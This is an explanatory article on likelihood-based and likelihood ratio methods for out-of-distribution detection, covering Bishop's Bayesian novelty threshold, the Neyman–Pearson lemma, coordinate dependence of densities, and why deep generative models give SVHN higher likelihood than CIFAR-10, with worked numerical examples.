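# Likelihood ratio methods for out-of-distribution detection

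## What does a likelihood say about an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same source as a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from that source are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD). One long-standing approach is to fit a generative model to the training data and treat a low probability under the model as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Such a model learns a probability distribution over whole inputs, such as images, sentences or stretches of DNA. Likelihood ratio methods also use a generative model, but they compare the probability it assigns to an input with a second quantity, such as the input's probability under another model.

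Most of these methods appeared after 2018, when *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al.) reported that deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to their own training data. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) still calls such likelihoods "notoriously unreliable indicators" of where an input comes from.

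### The task

Out-of-distribution detection is useful in practice because a classifier can confidently assign a class to an input that belongs to none of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. It had one output for each of the ten digits and none for "not a digit". Such errors can matter more when identifying bacteria from DNA, which Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria still unknown to science. A classifier trained on known species will assign many of those sequences to the wrong species, possibly with high confidence.

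A detector gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. In the standard setting, the designer has plenty of in-distribution data but no out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, and must still decide what should count as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an input that belongs to a known class but comes from a new domain. This input is OOD if the aim is to catch new domains, but not if the aim is to catch new classes.

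Researchers have not settled on a name for this problem. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and list four closely related tasks: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish some of these tasks. In their account, novelty detection treats the whole training set as one normal class, open-set recognition also requires the correct label on familiar inputs, and anomaly detection allows a few abnormal examples in the training set. They add that people use the names interchangeably in practice. Christopher Bishop used the term "novelty detection" in 1994 when he proposed putting a threshold on a learned density, the idea from which the likelihood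 methods developed.

### Log-likelihoods and bits per dimension

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A model of such images spreads a total probability of one over 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, so the share of any single image is far too small to handle directly. Researchers therefore work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood log p(x). The chain rule of probability splits it into one term per value:

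log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

Here D is the number of values, or dimensions. The log-likelihoods of images have magnitudes in the thousands because they sum 3,072 terms, each typically a small negative number. Natural logarithms give the total in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. To compare models, researchers usually quote bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by D. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

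*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) reached 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, that is about 8,970 bits, or a log-likelihood of roughly −6,200 nats. Giving all 256 values equal probability would take 8 bits per dimension, for a log-likelihood of about −17,000 nats. A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension between two images adds up to about 31 bits, which makes one image almost two billion times as probable as the other under the model.

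The negative log-likelihood in bits is also the length of the file that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would produce, so a more likely image compresses to a shorter file. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain this link for the average over a dataset in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*.

Many models treat pixel values as continuous, which makes p(x) a probability density. A density must be integrated over a region to give a probability, and it can exceed one. It also depends on the units. Dividing all pixel values by 256 raises the log-density of every CIFAR-10 image by about 17,000 nats without changing the pictures. Because the original pixel values are whole numbers, a continuous model can also reach arbitrarily high densities by placing ever narrower spikes on those numbers. The usual remedy is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to each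 value before training. The average log-density of the noisy data is then a lower bound on the log-probability that the model implies for the original pixels. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, a 2025 paper on diffusion likelihoods, still describes this step as standard practice.

### The models

Autoregressive models use the chain rule directly. They predict each element from the elements before it, and their log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities they assign to the elements. PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels above and to the left. For DNA, Ren and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory along the sequence. Current language models instead attend to many earlier words or word fragments at once to predict the next one.

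Normalizing flows learn a reversible map between an input x and a vector z of simple Gaussian noise. The density of x follows from the density of z and a correction for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around x:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Normalizing flows give an exact log-density, which made them attractive for OOD detection. The best-known flow in this literature is Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), which uses layers that rescale and shift one half of the values by amounts computed from the other half. It reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

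A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder maps an input to a distribution over hidden, or latent, variables, and the decoder maps latent values to a distribution over inputs. Computing the exact likelihood would require integrating over all latent values, so a VAE uses a computable lower bound on log p(x), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

A diffusion model is trained to predict the Gaussian noise added to data at many levels. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, notes that the noisy intermediate states act as latent variables, so the likelihood has a lower bound like the VAE's.

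### Entropy, KL divergence and what training fixes

Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. It is the average of minus log-probability under the source's own distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits per toss, because minus log-probability is 0.15 bits for a head and 3.32 bits for a tail, and tails are rare.

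Now take tosses of this biased coin and score them with a model of a fair coin. Every toss costs one bit, which is 0.53 bits more than the biased coin's own entropy. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the coin to the model: the average log-ratio of the true probabilities to the model's, taken under the true ones. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the order matters. Tosses of a fair coin, scored with a model of the biased one, cost 1.74 bits each, an excess of 0.74. The sum is general. For data from any source s and any model p,

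average of −log p(x) = entropy of s + KL divergence from s to p

and this holds just as well for a source that played no part in training.

Kingma and Welling (2019) point out in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that raising the average log-likelihood of the training data is the same as lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model, because the entropy of the training source is constant. But this average covers only in-distribution data, so it only weakly constrains the model on other inputs. Theis and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture that gives a good image model a weight of 1% and pure noise a weight of 99%. The log-likelihood of any image falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats out of several thousand, yet 99 of every 100 images drawn from the mixture are noise.

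The same arithmetic applies if the 99% goes to an excellent model of house numbers. This mixture would score almost perfectly on photographs and also give house numbers a high likelihood. A trained network won't necessarily behave this way, but if it did, its training score on photographs would barely change.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives five in-distribution inputs the scores 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and four OOD inputs the scores 7, 4, 2 and 1, where a high score is meant to indicate familiarity. The in-distribution input has the higher score in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, so the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 16/20, or 0.8. The AUROC can be read as the chance that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing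 gives 0.5.

Suppose instead that the in-distribution scores are 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the OOD scores are 9, 8, 6 and 5. The in-distribution score is higher in only two of the twenty pairs, so the AUROC is 0.1, which is worse than guessing. The score still separates the two groups well, but it ranks them in the wrong order, so multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.9. However, a designer without OOD examples doesn't know that the sign needs flipping, and a flip that improves detection of one kind of unfamiliar data may worsen detection of another.

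AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one, so a second measure is the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate. With in-distribution inputs as the positives, the true positive rate is the share of them that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. In the first example above, a threshold that accepts scores of 5 and higher accepts four of the five in-distribution inputs, a true positive rate of 80%, and one of the four OOD inputs, a false positive rate of 25%. In the reversed example, any threshold that accepts 80% of the in-distribution inputs also accepts all the OOD inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, fixed the true positive rate at 95%, which remains a common choice; Ren and colleagues used 80%.

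Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are, but their rarity matters to users. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises 495 false alarms, about five for every OOD input.

### The standard image pairs

Two pairs of datasets recur throughout this literature. In the first, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes) is in-distribution and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) is OOD. Both contain 32 × 32 colour images. In the second, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) is in-distribution and MNIST (handwritten digits) is OOD. Both contain 28 × 28 greyscale images. The image sizes within a pair must match because a log-likelihood summed over 784 values is not comparable with one summed over 3,072.

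People can easily tell the datasets in both pairs apart. Both are examples of far-OOD data, which differ from the training data in style and domain as well as content. Near-OOD data, such as photographs of a class left out of training, differ only in content. Yet when Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used its plain log-likelihood to detect SVHN, the AUROC was 0.095, and at a true positive rate of 80% the method classified every house number as familiar.

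### The likelihood ratio score

The methods that respond to this failure bring in a second distribution r(x), the reference distribution, and compute

score(x) = log p(x) − log r(x)

The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio p(x)/r(x). A high score marks an input as in-distribution and a low score as OOD. Some papers define the score with the opposite sign.

In an invented example, one image has a log-likelihood of −6,200 nats under the model and −6,900 under the reference, and a second image has −5,000 and −4,950. By likelihood alone, the second image looks more familiar by 1,200 nats. The ratio score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, +700 for the first image and −50 for the second, so by this score the first looks more familiar. Anything that raises both log-likelihoods equally cancels in the difference, including the arbitrary 17,000 nats that come from a change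 of pixel units.

Plain likelihood is the special case of the likelihood ratio in which r(x) is uniform. Log r(x) is then the same for every image, so subtracting it doesn't change how the images rank. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the optimal detector when OOD data are uniformly distributed. This is a strange assumption for images, because a picture drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like television static rather than a house number.

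## How did Bishop turn novelty detection into a comparison?

The uniform assumption goes back to Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop wrote that one obstacle to using neural networks in industry was the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained network would keep producing reliable outputs in routine service. A test set from the same source as the training data cannot demonstrate this, because an industrial plant can drift into conditions that neither set contains. Bishop therefore investigated how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, and described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty.

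The test case was a pipeline that carries oil, water and gas together. A related paper, *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, describes how such a flow can be measured. Gamma rays of two energies cross the pipe along several lines, and a neural network uses the readings to estimate how the three substances are arranged in the pipe and what fraction each makes up. The network replaces a physical model, which is hard to build because the substances can be arranged in so many ways. This variety also means that the network may receive novel inputs. If the readings come from an arrangement that was missing from the training data, the network still returns three fractions, with no indication that they are unreliable.

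Bishop's approach accepts an input when its density under the training distribution exceeds a threshold, as *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) recounts. Statisticians had used density thresholds since at least the 1970s, and Bishop also gave a reason for using them. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) credits Bishop with the view that detecting novelty means choosing between a model of familiar data and a model of novel data.

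### A threshold from Bayes' rule

Take a monitor with a single sensor that reads between 0 and 100. Let p(x) be the density of familiar readings and π the prior probability that a reading is novel. Nobody knows how novel readings behave, so give them the same density c everywhere in the range. The density must integrate to one over a range of length 100, which makes c = 0.01. Bayes' rule then gives

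P(novel | x) = πc / (πc + (1 − π) p(x))

The monitor flags a reading when novelty is the more probable explanation, that is, when this fraction exceeds one half. This happens when πc is larger than (1 − π) p(x), or

p(x) < cπ / (1 − π)

With π = 0.01 the threshold is 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0001.

Suppose familiar readings follow a Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. A reading of 60 has a density of 0.0108, close to c, so it is about equally likely under both explanations and the probability of novelty stays near its prior value of 1%. At 70, the density is 0.000027 and the probability of novelty is 79%. The boundaries lie at about 31.7 and 68.3. About one familiar reading in 4,000 falls outside them, while 63% of novel readings do if they are uniformly distributed. The monitor misses the other 37% because they fall in the same range as familiar readings.

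The threshold depends on the range the designer assumes for novel readings. If that range were 1,000 units instead of 100, c would drop to 0.001 and the accepted interval would widen to 28.8–71.2.

Dividing the inequality by c turns it into a comparison of p(x)/c with π/(1 − π). The left side is the likelihood ratio with a uniform reference distribution, so a threshold on the density is already a likelihood ratio test. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the ratio is the principled method, and that the later ratio methods are not corrections to a faulty detector.

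Applied literally to images, the rule would flag very little except static. For images of CIFAR-10's size, log c is about −17,035 nats, and with π = 0.01 the rule flags an image only if its log-likelihood is below about −17,040. Under PixelCNN++, typical photographs and images of house numbers have log-likelihoods more than 10,000 nats above that threshold, and raising π to 0.99 moves the threshold by only nine nats. In practice, designers ignore c and π and fix the true positive rate instead. Images rank in the same order whatever the values of c and π.

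### A state for unknown faults

Bishop presented a first version of *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1993) at a conference. Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (1993) used the same formula to monitor the antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. An earlier paper from the same line of work, Smyth and Mellstrom's *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, used density estimates to reject classes that were missing from a classifier's training data.

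Every four seconds, a network examined the antenna's sensor data and divided the probability among the normal state and three common faults. Thousands of other faults were possible, each very rare, but the network had to assign any of them to one of these four states. Smyth added a fifth state for everything else. Smyth modeled data from the known states with a mixture of ten Gaussians and data from the fifth state with a flat density over a bounded range. Bayes' rule gave the probability of the fifth state, and the network divided the rest among the other four.

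The system also included a hidden Markov model, which links successive estimates through assumptions about how long each state lasts. Smyth assumed that a known fault lasts an hour on average and an unknown one ten seconds.

In a test on a 34-metre antenna in California, engineers introduced two known faults, the first after 15 minutes. The system reported an unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, which looked like a false alarm until engineers inspected the sensor record and found large disturbances of unknown origin. The network without the extra state also detected an abnormality at that time but labelled it as one of the known faults. Smyth also tested the system on known faults that had been left out of training, and it classified them as unknown in every case. The paper gives no count of these trials and no false-alarm rate for them, so they show that the idea can work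 but not how often it does. The density model's task was also easy by later standards. Smyth used only two of the twelve available features for it because density estimates scale poorly with the number of dimensions.

Smyth used a flat density but called the choice of a distribution for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". Smyth also considered the alternative, setting a threshold by hand, problematic. With a prior density, the threshold at least follows from a stated assumption. Tighter limits on the features raise c, which increases the power to detect novelty.

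### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Bayes' rule requires a value for π, which a designer rarely knows. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, justifies the ratio without one. It assumes known distributions p for familiar data and q for novel data, and a fixed limit on the share of familiar inputs that a detector may wrongly flag. No detector within this limit catches more novel inputs than the one that flags x whenever q(x)/p(x) exceeds a constant, chosen so that the share of familiar inputs flagged equals the limit.

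The reason is the same as for spending a budget well. Flagging a particular input x costs p(x) in false alarms and gains q(x) in detections. The best plan is to flag the inputs with the highest gain per unit of cost first and to stop when the budget runs out. Here is an invented case with five possible readings:

| Reading | Familiar, p | Novel, q | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
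| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

With a budget of 10%, the ratio test flags C and catches 60% of novel readings. A threshold on p uses the same budget to flag D and E, the two rarest readings, and catches 20%. If always flagging the next reading would exceed the budget, the optimal detector flags it at random, just often enough to use what is left.

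If novel readings are instead uniform, with q = 0.2 for all five values, flagging D and E catches 40% of them, flagging C catches 20%, and the threshold on p becomes the optimal test. This is the optimality result of Järve and colleagues, who build on Bishop's rule.

The lemma implies that no detector can have a higher AUROC than the ratio test. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of familiar inputs a detector accepts against the share of novel inputs it accepts, as the threshold varies. For any given share of familiar inputs accepted, the ratio test accepts the fewest novel ones, so no other detector's curve rises above its curve at any point. In the table, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.83 and the density has an AUROC of 0.79. The prior π does not affect AUROC, because it shifts the threshold without changing the ranking of inputs.

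All of this presupposes that the designer knows q, and an optimal ranking against one q can be a poor ranking against another.

### Uniform in which coordinates?

If novel inputs are uniformly distributed, the share that a detector misses equals c times the volume of the region it accepts. By the lemma, a threshold on the density therefore accepts the smallest region that holds a given share of familiar data.

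Tax and Duin (2001) used this idea explicitly in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*. They assumed that outliers lie uniformly around the familiar class, generated artificial ones, and used the fraction that a classifier accepted to estimate the volume that the classifier covered. They noted that without some such assumption, a classifier could reach zero error on familiar data by accepting everything.

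The estimate requires more artificial outliers as dimensions are added. If familiar data fill a cube and outliers fill a cube with edges 10% longer, the outer cube has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions. (For 20 dimensions the paper gives a ratio of more than 3,000, but 1.1 to the power 20 is only 6.7.) In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the ratio would be about 10 to the power 127, and uniform outliers would almost never land near the data. Tax and Duin needed 100,000 artificial outliers for a reasonably reliable estimate even on handwritten threes, which they had reduced to about 30 dimensions.

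Volume and the meaning of "uniform" also depend on the coordinates used to record the data. Suppose droplets are spread evenly over the circular cross-section of a pipe with radius 1, and let x be a droplet's distance from the centre. A circle of radius x covers a fraction x² of the area, so it contains the same fraction of the droplets. The density of x is the slope of x², which is 2x. This density is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.8 at a distance of 0.9, so a detector that flags densities below 0.3 flags every droplet within 0.15 of the centre, even though the droplets are evenly spread.

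Suppose now that the instrument stores the squared distance, u = x². Each value of u corresponds to exactly one x, so no information is lost. But the density changes by the same stretching factor, the Jacobian, that normalizing flows correct for:

density of u = (density of x) / |du/dx| = 2x / 2x = 1

Every droplet now has the same probability density, so the detector can't use density to tell them apart. By contrast, the change of pixel units in the previous section shifted every log-density by the same amount, so the ranking stayed the same.

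The ratio of the data density to a fixed reference density stays the same when the coordinate changes. If a reference r is uniform in x, with density 1, its density in the new coordinate u is 1/(2x). The data density in u is 1, so the ratio is still 2x. Both densities acquire the same Jacobian, which cancels. This holds only if the reference distribution stays fixed. A designer who starts from u and chooses a new uniform reference there gets a ratio of 1 for every droplet.

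Le Lan and Dinh prove that this also happens in higher dimensions. For any strictly positive density on a convex region, they replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it, which makes the data uniform in a cube. A second construction can produce any ranking. It takes a continuous score s(x) bounded below by a positive constant, stretches the last coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x), and leaves the others unchanged. The new density is p(x) divided by this factor, which is s(x). Changing one coordinate is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, even when the model has learned the true density perfectly.

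Mapping all data to a standard form, such as the Gaussian that normalizing flows try to produce, does not avoid this problem in two or more dimensions. Their third result is that, for any two points inside the region, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges the points' densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map twists the space inside a small ball around the two points.

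They also built an example in ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all of the picture's 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels occupy only a thousandth of the colour volume that the black pixels do, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold flags only the dark grey.

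The importance of these results depends on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh propose. With unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a detector flags an object should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions it receives. Classification meets this standard, since a picture of a cat has the same correct label whether the file holds pixel values or an encrypted version of them. Le Lan and Dinh grant that images are rarely stored in coordinates built to fool a detector. But camera makers and dataset compilers do choose sensor responses, contrast processing and methods of shrinking images, seldom with anomaly detection in mind. Pixel densities can still succeed under these theorems, but only if the coordinates suit the anomalies, which the density itself cannot guarantee.

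Choosing coordinates is the same as choosing a reference. If the first construction is applied to a reference r instead of the data, r becomes uniform in the new coordinates and the density of familiar data becomes p(x)/r(x). Thresholding that density is the likelihood ratio test against r. Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation always makes OOD data uniform. The construction provides one when the OOD density is strictly positive on a convex region, but it requires already knowing the OOD distribution.

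The Jacobian argument applies to continuous densities, whereas PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values. Relabelling these values one for one doesn't change their probabilities. But with discrete data, someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of text, where splitting the same sentence into different units leads to different probabilities.

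### A learned alternative in speaker verification

Bishop and Smyth used a flat alternative because they had no data on what novelty would look like. Engineers working on speaker verification did have data for their alternative. They had to decide whether a recording came from the person the speaker claimed to be or from someone else, and recordings of other people are plentiful. In *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models*, Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn (2000) fitted one large mixture of Gaussians to speech from many people, called it a universal background model, and adapted a copy to each enrolled speaker. The score for a recording is its log-likelihood under the claimed speaker's model minus its log-likelihood under the background model. A sound that is common in everyone's speech raises both terms and adds little to the difference, whereas under a uniform alternative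 it would count in full as evidence for the claimed speaker.

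## Why can unfamiliar data receive a higher likelihood?

A likelihood threshold can miss unfamiliar images because most images share features, such as neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues measured how badly such a threshold can fail with deep generative models.

### The reversal

They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST. They then measured the likelihood of held-out images from the same dataset, of an OOD dataset and of two artificial inputs. These are the averages in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood:

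| Input | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One uniform shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| OOD dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Held-out in-distribution images | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

House numbers (SVHN) received a higher log-likelihood than photographs, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image. The whole histogram of house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers cannot explain the difference. A PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same shift on both pairs of datasets. Glow models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on ImageNet (a large and varied photo collection) also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their own data.

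The reversal disappears when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST gives clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured this asymmetry with RealNVP, an earlier flow from the same family as Glow. Its AUROC was 0.06 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD, and 0.98 the other way round.

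Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. The gap persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed it. They also split the log-likelihood into two parts, the density of the latent vector and the correction for stretching. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first part and much higher on the second. Yet a version of Glow whose stretching correction is the same for every image still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers.

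Later work has reproduced the CIFAR-10 result more reliably than the Fashion-MNIST one. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.08 for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, which is not a reversal. Kim and Yoon enlarged the greyscale images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels. This may explain why the reversal did not appear, though their models and training also differed from those in the earlier work.

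### A smaller variance around the same mean

For the version of Glow with a constant stretching correction, Nalisnick and colleagues could partly explain the gap. Picture the log-density as a dome centred on the average image. Data that bunch near the top of the dome have a higher average log-density than data spread down its sides, even if the model learned the dome from the spread-out data. For two datasets with the same mean, a second-order approximation gives

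difference in mean log p ≈ ½ × curvature × difference in variance

with one such term for each pixel value. The curvature of a dome is negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood.

SVHN has a smaller variance than CIFAR-10 in all three colour channels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the channel variances summed over an image are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The means are similar, differing by less than 38 of the 256 brightness levels everywhere. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation also predicts that fading images towards grey will raise their likelihood, and fading did so for both datasets.

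This account is rough because the approximation is accurate only near the mean image and the calculation treats correlated pixels as uncorrelated.

### Why not flip the sign?

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would help to catch the house numbers, but it would also rank random noise as more familiar than photographs, because noise has by far the lowest likelihood of the four inputs in the table above.

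With real datasets, too, flipping the sign of the likelihood score would improve detection of some unfamiliar data and worsen detection of other data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on CelebA had an AUROC of 0.063 against SVHN and 0.677 against CIFAR-10. A flip would change these to 0.937 and 0.323. For a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, it would raise the AUROC against MNIST from 0.108 to 0.892 and lower the AUROC against NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, from 0.721 to 0.279.

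### The entropy account

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with the identity that splits an average log-likelihood into entropy and KL divergence. For OOD data with distribution q and entropy H(q), scored by a model p, it reads

mean of log p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The same holds for in-distribution data, whose distribution we can call p\*. OOD data therefore have the higher average log-likelihood whenever

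H(q) + KL(q‖p) < H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

Even if the model fits its training source perfectly, so that the last term is zero, OOD data with low enough entropy will still score higher. The asymmetry also follows, because under a model trained on house numbers, photographs score lower due to both their higher entropy and their KL divergence from the model.

Nobody knows the true entropy of SVHN or CIFAR-10, but the Glow results give a rough idea of the sizes. Held-out house numbers cost 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under the one trained on CIFAR-10, so using the wrong model costs only 0.332 bits extra. Photographs cost 1.407 bits more than house numbers even when each dataset has its own model. The difference between 1.407 and 0.332 is the reversal of 1.075 bits. For digits and clothing, the same sum is 1.696 − 0.571 = 1.125. (A dataset's cost under its own model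 is only an upper limit on its entropy, so these figures are a guide and not a measurement.)

Subtracting the log-likelihood under a reference distribution r removes the entropy. The average of log r(x) over the same data is −H(q) − KL(q‖r), and so

mean of [log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem suggest that this cancellation is why likelihood ratios work, but they ran no experiments to test this. They add that the model must fit the in-distribution data well, and that the reference should be, at least roughly, no further from the OOD data than from the in-distribution data.

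### A worked Gaussian example

Even a perfect model of one-dimensional data can assign OOD data a higher average log-likelihood, as in this case based on an example from Zhang and Wischik. If in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a perfect model has log-density −0.919 − x²/2. The average of x² is the variance, so the mean log-density is −1.42 for in-distribution data and −1.04 for OOD data from N(0, 0.25). The OOD data have an entropy 0.69 nats lower than the in-distribution data, which raises their mean log-density by that amount, while their KL divergence from the model lowers it by only 0.32 nats.

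Now compare two references, one wider than the model and one narrower. The last column adds a second kind of OOD data, more spread out than the in-distribution data:

| Score | In-distribution, N(0, 1) | OOD, N(0, 0.25) | OOD, N(0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p(x) alone | −1.42 | −1.04 | −2.92 |
| Ratio with reference N(0, 4) | 0.32 | 0.60 | −0.81 |
| Ratio with reference N(0, 0.25) | 0.81 | −0.32 | 5.31 |

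The entropy cancels in both ratios, but with the wide reference, the narrow OOD data still scores higher than the in-distribution data. With the narrow reference, the in-distribution data scores higher than the narrow OOD data, but the spread-out OOD data gets the highest score in the table.

With a reference of variance s², the score is a constant minus (x²/2)(1 − 1/s²). Any reference wider than the model therefore ranks inputs exactly as plain likelihood does, and any narrower one reverses that order. In this example, the ratio that works for the narrow data ranks inputs by negative likelihood and has the same drawbacks as that score. The reference must suit the OOD data as well as cancel the entropy.

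In one dimension the reversal is mild, with an AUROC of 0.30 for plain likelihood. Over 3,072 independent coordinates of this kind, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the average gap in log-likelihood grows to 1,152 nats, while the difference between a random OOD input and a random in-distribution one has a standard deviation of only about 40 nats. By Chebyshev's inequality, which Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use to get from averages to individual inputs, the OOD input therefore has the higher likelihood in more than 99.8% of such pairs.

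### Typical sets

The high-dimensional Gaussian also illustrates an older explanation, that a model can assign high density to a region where its samples almost never fall. The Gaussian's density is highest at the origin, but its samples have an average squared distance of 3,072 from the origin, so nearly all of them lie close to a shell of radius 55. The narrow OOD data lie near a radius of 28, where the density is higher than at the shell but samples are very rare.

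In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that images of house numbers lie in a high-likelihood region outside the typical set of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. A model's typical set contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to the model's entropy, and most of its samples come from this set. An input can fall outside the set because its likelihood is too high or too low. In support, they note that an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a Fashion-MNIST model, even though that model never generates all-black images. Likewise, the Glow model never generates anything resembling a house number.

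The typicality test works on a batch of M inputs that are assumed to share a source. It estimates the model's entropy as the average of −log p(x) over the training set. To set a threshold, it draws many batches of size M from held-out in-distribution data and measures how far each batch's average −log p(x) is from this estimate. The threshold is the distance that 99% of these batches fall within. The test flags a new batch if its average is further than this from the estimate in either direction.

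With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. Many applications need a decision on each input alone, which is harder. Kim and Yoon scored single images by their distance from the average log-likelihood. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC was 0.49 for Glow and 0.89 for ResFlow, a more recent flow.

Larger batches do not help the typicality test if OOD data have the same average likelihood as in-distribution data. In the Gaussian example, the point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has exactly the average log-density of a sample, although no one would mistake it for a random draw. Nalisnick and colleagues found this problem with real images. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST produced almost the same histogram of likelihoods for NotMNIST as for Fashion-MNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches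 even at M = 25. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the histograms for CelebA and CIFAR-10 peaked in nearly the same place. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object to the test on these grounds, since it accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data.

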